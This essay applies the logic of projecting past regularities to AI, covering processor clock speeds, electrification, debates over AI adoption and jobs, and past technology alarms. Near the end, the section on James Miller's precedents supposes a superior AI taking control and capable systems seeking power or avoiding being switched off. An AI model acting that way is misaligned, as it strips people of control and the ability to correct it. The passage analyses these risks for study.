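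In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. Anyone who had projected the old period would have been wrong. But the law of gravity still held, and astronomers used it to work out the new orbit.

The argument therefore weakens predictions that depended on nobody interfering, but not the laws people use to predict the effects of interfering. Ćirković and Walker accept something like this. They agree that natural scientists will probably get better at predicting events that nobody can influence, but they expect such events to become rarer.

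Their second premise seems too strong. People who can interfere with something may not want to. If astronomers would otherwise be 99.9 per cent sure of the date in 2061, and there is one chance in 10,000 that somebody will move the comet, they should still be 99.89 per cent sure. People also use technology to make things more predictable. The temperature in an office with a thermostat is much easier to forecast than the temperature outside, and a dam can make the flow of a river steadier. Such regularities last as long as somebody has the means and the motive to maintain them, so that is the fact to check.

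Ćirković and Walker expect prediction to become even harder if people create beings far more intelligent than themselves, perhaps as AI. Humans might then be as unable to predict events as apes are in a world that humans run. This may be right about the details, but an amateur can confidently predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Similarly, we may still be able to make some forecasts about capable systems if we know what they are trying to do.

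The argument most weakens generalizations about technology that depended on what machines could not do, because AI is changing what they can do. It does less to weaken the generalization that new products have faults, which depended mainly on how little their makers could foresee. The argument also favours neither optimists nor pessimists. If the return of jobs after past inventions has become a less reliable guide, so has the steady improvement of past technologies, which people often project onto AI when they argue that it will soon be able to do everything.

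### A procedure for checking a projection

The material theory suggests checking any projection from past technologies by first naming the fact that made the regularity hold, then asking whether that fact holds for AI and writing down what one would expect to observe if it no longer did.

Norton's example of snowy winters shows why it helps to watch the fact a regularity depends on as well as the regularity itself. If every winter in a town has been snowy, that record justifies expecting snow next winter if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming. Thermometers can detect the warming while the winters are still snowy.

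New machines have had faults that their makers discovered only once the machines were in use, because makers could not try everything that customers would do with them. This limit seems to apply at least as much to AI systems, which people use for an enormous variety of tasks. We would have evidence that it no longer applied if, for several releases in a row, a company's own tests had already found nearly all the faults that customers later reported.

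### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

One regularity in computer processors lasted for more than thirty years and then failed. A processor works in step with a clock that ticks millions or billions of times a second. Other things being equal, a faster clock means a faster computer. These are the top clock speeds of some Intel processors when they went on sale.

| Year | Processor | Clock speed (millions of ticks a second) |
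|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 |
| 1978 | 8086 | 5 |
| 1989 | 486 | 25 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6,200, in short bursts |

Between 1971 and 2004 processor clock speeds rose about 5,000-fold, or 30 per cent a year. Another twenty years at that rate would have brought them to about 670 billion ticks a second. In 2024 they were about 6 billion, having grown 2.5 per cent a year since 2004.

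The licensing fact was that engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip too hot. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 how this could work. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for each volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49 of what it was. Its area has also shrunk to 0.49, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before, although the clock is 43 per cent faster.

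Manufacturers did not follow this recipe exactly. They kept to 5 volts for much of the 1980s and let chips get hotter, and they also gained speed by dividing the work into shorter steps. But they could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. A chip designed for a lower voltage uses transistors that switch on at a lower voltage, and each tenth of a volt taken off that level increases the leakage very roughly tenfold. By 2004 processors ran at about 1.3 volts, which left little to cut. If the voltage stays the same in the calculation above, so does the power of each transistor, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. The fastest Pentium 4 could already give off about 115 watts. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a version that would have reached 4 billion ticks a second.

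Someone who watched only clock speeds would have had no warning. Clock speeds doubled between November 2000 and November 2002, and in its 2001 roadmap the semiconductor industry projected that they would pass 11 billion cycles a second by 2010. But anyone who had named the licensing fact would have known to look at voltage and heat, where there were already signs of trouble. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior engineer at Intel, warned that if the trend continued, chips would produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by about 2005.

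The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, because this regularity depended on whether engineers could make transistors smaller, not on whether the clock ran faster. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Apple's M1 chip of 2020 had 16 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This did little for programs that must do one step after another, but it greatly helped programs that can do many calculations at once, such as neural networks. This is one reason AI kept gaining from better chips long after clock speeds had stopped rising.

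The record up to 2004 therefore fitted both forecasts, but a forecaster who projected "faster clocks" that year would have been badly wrong, while one who projected "more calculations a second" would have done well. The same check applies to a forecast that computing for AI will keep getting cheaper. One of the facts that justify this forecast is that engineers can still get more calculations out of each unit of electricity. If several new generations of chips barely improved that figure, the forecast would be doubtful, even if companies were still building larger data centres and total computing power was still rising.

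## Worked cases: slow adoption and the return of lost jobs

In arguments about AI and work, people often cite two claims from economic history as reassurance. The first is that general-purpose technologies take decades to change the economy, and the second is that new work replaces the work people lose to machines. These claims depend on different facts, but evidence for one can easily look like evidence for the other.

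### How electricity reached the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to figures from the economist Paul David repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

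For about thirty years, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions cannot explain the change.

Part of the delay came from the old factories. A steam engine drove long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners whose buildings and shafts still worked had little reason to scrap them, so many added electric motors that each turned a section of the old shafting. Companies saved much more when they built new single-storey plants, gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

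Other causes had less to do with factory design. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, once large regional stations replaced small generators on factory sites. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright think that electric power and higher wages together produced the surge. A forecaster who applies "about forty years" to AI is therefore also assuming that something will affect its adoption as the war and the immigration laws affected electrification.

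### Stating the claim about slow adoption

Written out, the claim might look like this:

- Class: general-purpose technologies.
- Property: at least twenty years pass between the first commercial sales and a clear rise in productivity across the economy.
- Past cases: steam, electricity and computers.
- Range: all later general-purpose technologies, including AI.

James Watt's first engines went to work in 1776, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam raised British productivity most after 1850, roughly 75 years later. Companies could buy computers from 1951, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, roughly 45 years later.

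What the claim implies for AI depends on the starting date. Companies were already selling AI programs called expert systems in the early 1980s. If the count starts there, the twenty years ended in the early 2000s, and the claim implies nothing about what happens next. Most people who make the claim have language models in mind, so counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is fairer. The claim then rules out a clear, economy-wide rise in productivity before about 2042.

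### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will follow the pattern of electricity. They expected AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new method has no economic effect until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work.

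They gave reasons why each step is slow. Hospitals and courts cannot adopt a system until they trust it, and tests can mislead. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One problem was that the tool had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Regulators also require evidence before they allow such tools. Adoption is slow even in less dangerous work, because much of what employees know is not written down and an AI system has to pick it up separately in each organisation.

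Self-driving cars are their main example of the difference between a simulation and the world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not let a car learn by crashing. Showing that the cars are safe is also slow, because Americans die in road accidents only about once per 100 million miles of driving. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are no worse. A more intelligent car would still have to drive that far, although a company might reach a conclusion sooner by counting less serious accidents.

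Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their view in September 2025 in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology. Many readers had become more sympathetic to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, but the two replied that this was a misunderstanding, because they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly. They also distinguished deployment (giving people access) from diffusion (people changing what they do). Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

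They described their thesis as nearly tautological to those who share their view of how technology affects society, which makes it harder to test. In a July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. A generalization with this exception can never fail unless its supporters specify beforehand what would count as a discontinuity. Narayanan did name one, so the exception is more like the ban on lead paint than the date in "grue".

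### The case for a faster spread

The strongest rival hypothesis explains the same three delays but makes a different prediction for AI. On this hypothesis, general-purpose technologies take decades to spread when their users must first replace expensive equipment and then learn by trial and error how to use it. Factory owners had to do both, but a company that wants to use a language model already has the computers and the internet connection, and can ask the model for help in learning to use it.

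The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The reply argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, contracts and training, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anybody. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

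Surveys of doctors' use of AI are less decisive than they seem, because "uses AI" covers everything from transcribing dictated notes to choosing a treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. People who think adoption is slow and people who think it is fast can each find a true figure about doctors that supports their view.

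AI may also do some of the adapting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a social media site's recommendation system still needs perhaps a million lines of hand-written code. By 2026 this was a poor example. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* observes that some companies write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has written about 90 per cent of itself.

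Electrification also counts somewhat against the rival. Owners who attached motors to their old shafts adopted electricity without replacing much, but they gained little until they rebuilt the plant. An office that gives its staff a chatbot and keeps its old procedures may be in a similar position. AI runs on existing devices, which removes one cause of delay, but companies still have to reorganise. However, the factories that gained most in the 1920s were often new. If founders can start a company around AI in a few months, old companies may lose their customers before they finish reorganising.

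The two camps also disagree about who has to adopt AI for it to change the world. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, *AI 2027* imagines a laboratory developing superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on lessons from earlier products in use. The AI Futures Project cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. If AI companies can use their own models to build much better ones, and the better ones can find ways round bureaucratic obstacles, it hardly matters that hospitals are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no improvement in a system's design removes obstacles outside the system, such as a law that requires a clinical trial.

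### What the figures from late 2026 bear on

By the end of 2026, figures were available for several steps between a new model and a richer economy. In December, Fortune reported on the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Gallup surveyed employees in the third quarter, and McKinsey surveyed companies for an August report. The economist Jason Furman reviewed the evidence on productivity in November.

| Finding | Source | Part of the claim it bears on |
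|---|---|---|
| A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. | Census Bureau | How many firms have started |
| 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent use it daily. | Gallup | How much people use it |
| 37 per cent of companies report any effect on operating profit, a share that has stopped rising. | McKinsey | Whether the users gain |
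| Signs of productivity gains are "debatable and not large". | Furman | Whether the whole economy gains |

Companies have started using AI far sooner than factories started using electricity, but trying a chatbot is not comparable to running a factory on motors. Regular use of AI is much less common than occasional use, and the gains have so far been hard to find. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a conference in November that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*).

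Four years without a clear rise in productivity is only weak evidence that AI will spread slowly, since many people who expect it to spread fast would not have expected a rise by now either. Suppose this outcome was 95 per cent likely if AI spreads slowly and 60 per cent likely if it spreads fast. Someone who started at even odds should now think slow spread about 61 per cent likely.

The claim seems reasonable to project onto hospitals, schools, banks and government offices, where the facts behind it mostly still hold. These institutions have to satisfy regulators, and their staff have to agree on new ways of working. Even there, "decades" may be too long, because a hospital can use AI without a new building, and adoption lags have been shrinking. The claim is much less reasonable to project onto software companies and AI laboratories, which have few such obstacles and whose staff build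 these tools themselves. American output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the Second World War. If it grew by more than 3.5 per cent a year for five years running before 2035, the claim would have failed.

### How new work has replaced old

The claim that new work replaces lost work also needs a more exact property. It might mean that nearly everyone who wants a job can find one, or that the new work is worth as much to workers collectively as the work they lost. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that treats these two outcomes separately.

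Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the economy as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. They use "displacement" for automation moving tasks from people to machines, and "reinstatement" for technology creating new tasks that people do. Higher productivity makes goods cheaper and raises demand, which helps workers in the tasks they keep.

Suppose there are 100 equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, workers receive 60 per cent of national income. If machines take over 10 of these tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 per cent. If 10 new tasks then replace 10 that machines did, and people do the new ones, the share returns to 60 per cent. If machines do the new ones too, the share stays at 50 per cent, and automating 10 more of the workers' tasks lowers it to 40.

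New tasks restore labor's share of income in the model only because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have an advantage over machines in the newest tasks. The assumption is sensible for the twentieth century, but the model gives forecasters no evidence that it holds for AI, which is what they need to find out.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. The later period is a counterexample to the claim that new tasks fully make up for lost ones, but not to the claim that most people who want work can find it, because employment kept growing.

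David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked directly for new work in *New Frontiers* (2024) by comparing successive editions of the index of job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their jobs. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that the index did not list in 1940. The additions include mental-health counsellor, conference planner and wind turbine technician.

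They also matched job titles to the text of patents and found that new kinds of work appeared mostly where inventions made workers more useful, and less often where inventions did the workers' tasks for them. Since about 1980, automation had reduced demand for workers more than it did before, while the other kind of invention had not raised demand any more than before. The return of work has therefore depended on the kind of machines people invented, so this regularity is weaker evidence about AI than it would seem from the 60 per cent figure alone.

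### The comparison with horses

Machines have displaced horses as well as people. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that the number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million, long after the railway and the steam engine had taken over much of their work. Railways brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses pulled them the last few miles. Then companies and farmers bought lorries, buses and tractors, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were at work.

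An observer in 1900 could have made Polemic Paine's argument about horses. Machines had been taking horses' work for seventy years, and each time the horses had found other work. This record fits two generalizations equally well. One is that displaced workers find new work, and the other is that they find it only until machines can do everything they do for less than it costs to keep them. Both implied the same outcomes for horses until the early twentieth century, and both have implied the same outcomes for people so far.

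People differ from horses in important ways. Horses could not learn to drive the lorries or start a business, and their work depended almost entirely on muscle. They also did not vote or own shares. Voters can tax the owners of machines, which might matter a great deal for whether people have enough to live on. But a tax would not give people their work back, so this difference does not support the claim about jobs.

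Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use AI where its advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct as far as it goes, but it sets no lower limit on wages.

Suppose an hour of computing produces 10 contracts or 20 letters, and an hour of a person's work produces 1 contract or 5 letters. If an hour of computing costs $100, competition brings the price of a contract to $10 and of a letter to $5. A person can then earn $25 an hour writing letters, although AI writes them four times as fast. If the cost of computing falls to $2 an hour, a letter sells for 10 cents, and the same person earns 50 cents an hour. Letters and contracts will also be cheap, but food and rent may not be, because they depend on land and energy.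 Clark similarly says that there was always a wage at which somebody would have employed the horses, but that it did not cover their feed.

Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), about a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Some people might still work, but their pay would approach the cost of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income would approach zero. This is consistent with the earlier model because Restrepo dropped the assumption that people keep an advantage in new tasks.

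### Whether people stay better or cheaper at something

The licensing fact is that people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. This seems to have held for AI as of 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (May 2026) noted that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that radiologists' numbers and pay were still rising. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan suggested that Hinton's mistake was to treat a job as nothing but a bundle of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) similarly predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs.

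Several economists expected people's advantage to last. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in Chinese, Acemoglu predicted that AI would be able to entirely replace less than 5 per cent of work within ten years. He argued that people can reason from a few examples and learn from one another, while AI is good at finding patterns in huge amounts of data, so companies should build tools that help workers, such as software that teachers can use to predict which pupils will struggle. But he thinks that the industry is trying to automate as much as it can, and that this could increase unemployment and inequality. For Acemoglu, the licensing fact therefore depends partly on what companies choose to build.

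Autor said in a June 2026 discussion that technology complements and creates as well as automating, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. In September, Smith (2026) complained in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that people in San Francisco's technology industry mostly take it as an article of faith that AI displaces workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers now watch over automated lines. They think companies will pay for this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. *AI is not normal technology* answers with the history of chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. Such teams beat the best computers for some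 years, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer added anything.

Chess shows another way people can keep work. Computers play far better than any grandmaster, but audiences still prefer to watch grandmasters. The economist Alex Imas has suggested that people may spend more and more of their income on things whose value depends on the person who made them. The essay accepts this only in part, because tastes change. People once paid bards, and now they mostly watch television. Television still employs actors and writers, but far fewer than the number of bards needed to have one in every village.

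The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, only better. If it will, theahura considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will remain for humans. That goes a little too far, since it ignores cost and the preference for human workers. Still, whether AI will become that capable is the most important question, and a census of past job titles can't answer it.

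### Extending what AI already does

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do raise the new riddle again. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argued that economists tend to expect AI to do its current tasks, and a few similar ones, better and more cheaply. This approach works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but badly for tasks it cannot do at all, and Erdil expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks of the second kind.

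Erdil's main target is an estimate that Acemoglu made in 2024, that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to output over ten years. Language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages. Automating them would be worth the cost for about 23 per cent of those, which leaves

0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Companies would save about 30 per cent of the labour cost on them, and labour is about half of the total cost, so they would save 15 per cent overall. Producing the same things for 85 per cent of the cost is a productivity gain of about 17.6 per cent, and

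0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 per cent, close to Acemoglu's own figure. Erdil has no quarrel with the arithmetic, and calls the result a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models. But if AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks, and automating half of those were worth the cost, the same sum would give about 5 per cent.

Earlier forecasters made the same mistake, according to Erdil. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers would do well only where a programmer could write out the rules. This was a version of the routine-work generalization, which has since failed for language models. Later in the decade, economists called AI a technology for making predictions, which described most of the systems of that time. A 2016 table of AI's abilities omits programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.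 Each time, the forecasters projected "does what present AI does, only better", although "gains abilities that present AI lacks" fitted the same history.

We cannot tell from the second description which abilities will come next, or when. Erdil suggests starting with the human brain, which is proof that a physical system can do these tasks. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person of thirty has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning up to that age takes about 10^24 operations. AI companies can already afford that much computing, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's, which evolution found with at most 10^45 operations.

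Erdil supposes that finding such a method will take somewhere between the amount of computing people have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten, giving about a 20 per cent chance of finding the method by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 per cent because companies can make up for a worse method with more computing.

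The result depends heavily on treating factors of ten as equally likely, just as Carnap's results depended on which possibilities he chose to weight equally. Nobody has a strong reason to prefer this choice, so I would not base career plans on the 10 per cent figure. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is more convincing than the alternative. *AI is not normal technology* mentions that an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Nobody could have predicted this by listing what AI could do in 2016 and assuming a small improvement in each ability. A forecaster who assumes that people will keep the tasks AI cannot do today is relying on a kind of argument with a poor record.

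It is therefore reasonable to project that new work will replace lost work while a good share of new tasks still require people, as they did in 2026. The past pattern gives little reason to expect work to return if AI becomes able to learn most new tasks as they appear, at lower cost than a person.

### Accepting one claim and rejecting the other

A person can consistently believe that AI will spread slowly and that lost work will not come back. The speed of adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change, whereas the return of work depends on what people can do that machines cannot do more cheaply. *AI is not normal technology* comes close to this position. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth about the labour market of 2035, but doubts that many jobs will survive once AI and robots have spread.

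Suppose machines take over 2 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year. If people gain as many new tasks as they lose, their total amount of work stays about the same. If machines also do all the new tasks, then after thirty years people have 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent, of the work they started with. This decline would be gradual, and the loss in any single year would look much like losses that economies have absorbed before.

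In a reply to Thompson in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their argument about the labour market rests on the speed of diffusion. This supports the prediction that jobs will not disappear quickly. To predict that new jobs will keep replacing the lost ones, they also need their claim that people will move to tasks that nobody has automated, such as controlling AI. Someone may instead expect AI to spread within a few years, put many people out of work, and then create plenty of new jobs for them.

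Low unemployment in 2026 does not settle which combination is right, because unemployment would be low at this point whether or not lost work eventually returns. If only 16 per cent of employees use AI every day, few people have yet lost work to it. Better evidence would come from industries where AI is already widespread. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it, and they are also inventing new tasks, such as testing AI agents and correcting their output. If these firms are still hiring people for such tasks several years after AI became able to do them, people have kept an advantage of some kind. If the firms hand each new task to AI within months, the English horses of 1901 are a better guide than the farmhands.

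## Worked case: the safety record of past technologies

People also appeal to history to answer warnings that AI will do enormous harm. Marie Boran's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, collects past alarms that now look silly. Victorians thought cycling would give women "bicycle face" or drive them mad. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a controlled monster that might soon take control. In 1992 Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times*, and words like "frankenfish" and "frankencorn" followed over the next decade. Boran predicts that in thirty years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s.

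The podcast *Pessimists Archive* gathers stories of the same kind. Its manifesto calls the old fears about the phone, the bicycle and the novel "foolish" and asks why we can't trust our own history. Applied to AI, the argument is that earlier alarms about new technologies proved wrong, so alarms about AI will too. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) criticizes the manifesto.

### Which alarms proved wrong

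Two other claims about history sound similar, but neither implies that the fears about past technologies were false. The first is that technology makes lives better. Schlott argues this in a commentary for the Cato Institute that calls history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times", and so does an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), which lists inventions from farming and iron to vaccines and computers. The second comes from Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, which observes that people who opposed new technologies rarely won, beginning with a Venetian monk who campaigned against the printing press in the 1470s. People who warned that cars would kill a great many pedestrians, for example, were right, but they lost the argument, and most of us are still glad to have cars.

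The class therefore has to be warnings that a new technology would do serious harm, and the property has to be that the harm did not happen. As a claim about all warnings, this is false. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned against adding lead to petrol, and the lead poisoned people for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which they did. At best the claim is true of most warnings, and showing that would require counting them.

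Boran and the podcast pick out fears that now seem foolish. They offer many examples but no count. In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner published something closer to a count. They identified 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, meaning that officials had acted against a risk that was minor or did not exist. After checking each case against the evidence, they found that only four were false alarms: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a blight of American maize and the swine flu of 1976. The others included real risks, risks that scientists were still debating, and alarms on which officials had never acted.

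This result does not show that only four alarms in 88 are false, because the researchers started from alleged false alarms and their definition excluded any that officials ignored, such as bicycle face. It is still a good reason to check a list of failed alarms before projecting from it. Boran's list is short enough to check here.

| Alarm | Did people go ahead? | Did the harm follow? |
|---|---|---|
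| Cycling will damage women's faces and minds. | Yes | No |
| Genetically modified food will harm the people who eat it. | Yes, for about thirty years | There is no good evidence that it has |
| Tiny self-copying machines will consume all life on earth ("grey goo"). | No, nobody has built one | Nobody has put it to the test |
| Thinking machines will take control. | Only recently | It is too early to say |

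Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, described the grey goo scenario in 1986. The Royal Society later concluded that it lay too far in the future to concern regulators. That may well have been right, but it would mean that the warning cannot yet be counted as a failed prediction. The warning about thinking machines is an even worse example for Boran's purpose. Alan Turing said around 1950 that we should expect machines to take control, but he gave no date. People give the same warning about AI today, so Turing's version cannot be treated as a separate, failed warning that counts against the current one.

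### What a poor record would show

Suppose that most alarms about past technologies were false. A smoke detector that goes off whenever somebody makes toast also has a poor record. Its owner is right to stop treating the noise as evidence of a fire, but it isn't evidence against one either. If people raise alarms about every new technology, whether or not it is dangerous, then an alarm about AI is very weak evidence either way, and we have to look at the reasons behind it.

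Boran cites a 1999 paper in which George Gaskell, of the London School of Economics, wrote that the volume of media coverage predicted how much the public feared a technology, while the actual risk did not. That is a reason to disregard both public fear and public calm.

Boran concedes that the loudest warnings about AI now come from the people who build it, and thinks this is new. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, is suspicious of these warnings because an executive whose company is about to sell shares may gain from a frightening prediction. She also calls our record of predicting disruptive technologies abysmal. She is right, but that record includes reassuring predictions too. In 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran, the leading nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford said that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine.

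### Miller's precedents

The economist James Miller also projects from history, but he chooses a different class of past cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller 2026) lists thirteen ways an AI far more capable than people could go wrong. For each, it gives precedents in which something similar has already done serious harm.

The first is that a more capable party can take control of a less capable one. Hernán Cortés defeated the far more numerous Aztecs with a small force, largely by allying with peoples the Aztecs had subjected. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up with its own army and the power to tax. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but so many employees and investors depended on him that he was back within five days. The AI that people warn about would fall under both Boran's class of warnings and Miller's class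 of encounters between unequal parties.

Miller chose his cases by their outcome, as Boran did. A list of only successful conquests leaves out the Norse settlers who gave up on North America about a thousand years ago and the Italian army that Ethiopia defeated at Adwa in 1896. Miller mentions rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes on Guam, but by ecologists' rough rule, only about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes itself, and only about one in ten of those becomes a pest (mammals and birds succeed much more often). Hand-picked cases are enough for Miller's stated aim of showing that the worries about superintelligence extend existing patterns, but they do not show how often to expect those patterns.

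His second worry is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so capable systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals. The variety of his cases is useful here, because the Bolsheviks, the Jesuits and the US Department of Homeland Security had very different aims and all sought power. Even a tumour diverts blood to itself and evades the immune system.

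But natural selection shaped the people who ran the organisations, and a very similar process favours the tumour cells that multiply fastest. The cases therefore fit "products of natural selection seek power" just as well as they fit "capable systems seek power". Only the second generalization implies that capable AI will seek power, because companies produce AI by training. More conquests and revolutions will not show which generalization is right, but experiments on trained systems might, by testing whether those systems try to gain resources or avoid being switched off when this would help them finish a task.

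### Tooze's objection to historical comparisons

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) doubts the practice of drawing comparisons with history. He thinks that people who feel uncertain choose historical stories with reassuring endings, usually without mentioning the endings. Someone who warns of a new fascism also reminds us that fascism lost, and someone who compares AI to the nuclear arms race is choosing a race that the world has survived so far. Tooze suspects that people would not make such comparisons so lightly if the stories ended in disaster, and he worries that they will fail to notice when their situation is unprecedented.

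Tooze's suspicion fits the bicycle and the telephone well. We find these examples consoling because we already know how they turned out. Miller's essay is a counterexample, since things ended very badly for the Aztecs.

Tooze's main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He denies that the AI race is a repeat of it, because AI runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He endorses a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a good reason to drop the comparison if the question is how easily a government could stop the race. But the reason itself relies on a better projection from history, since we know from earlier industries that governments find it hard to close an industry on which many people's savings depend.

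A situation's being new also doesn't imply that it is dangerous. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe prominent debates about AI as subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change. Boran and Miller do seem to disagree in this way, but they needn't continue to if they can explain why the past cases turned out as they did.

### Accidents that people could learn from

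In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal cracked. They found that repeated flights weakened the fuselage, and designers of later airliners allowed for it.

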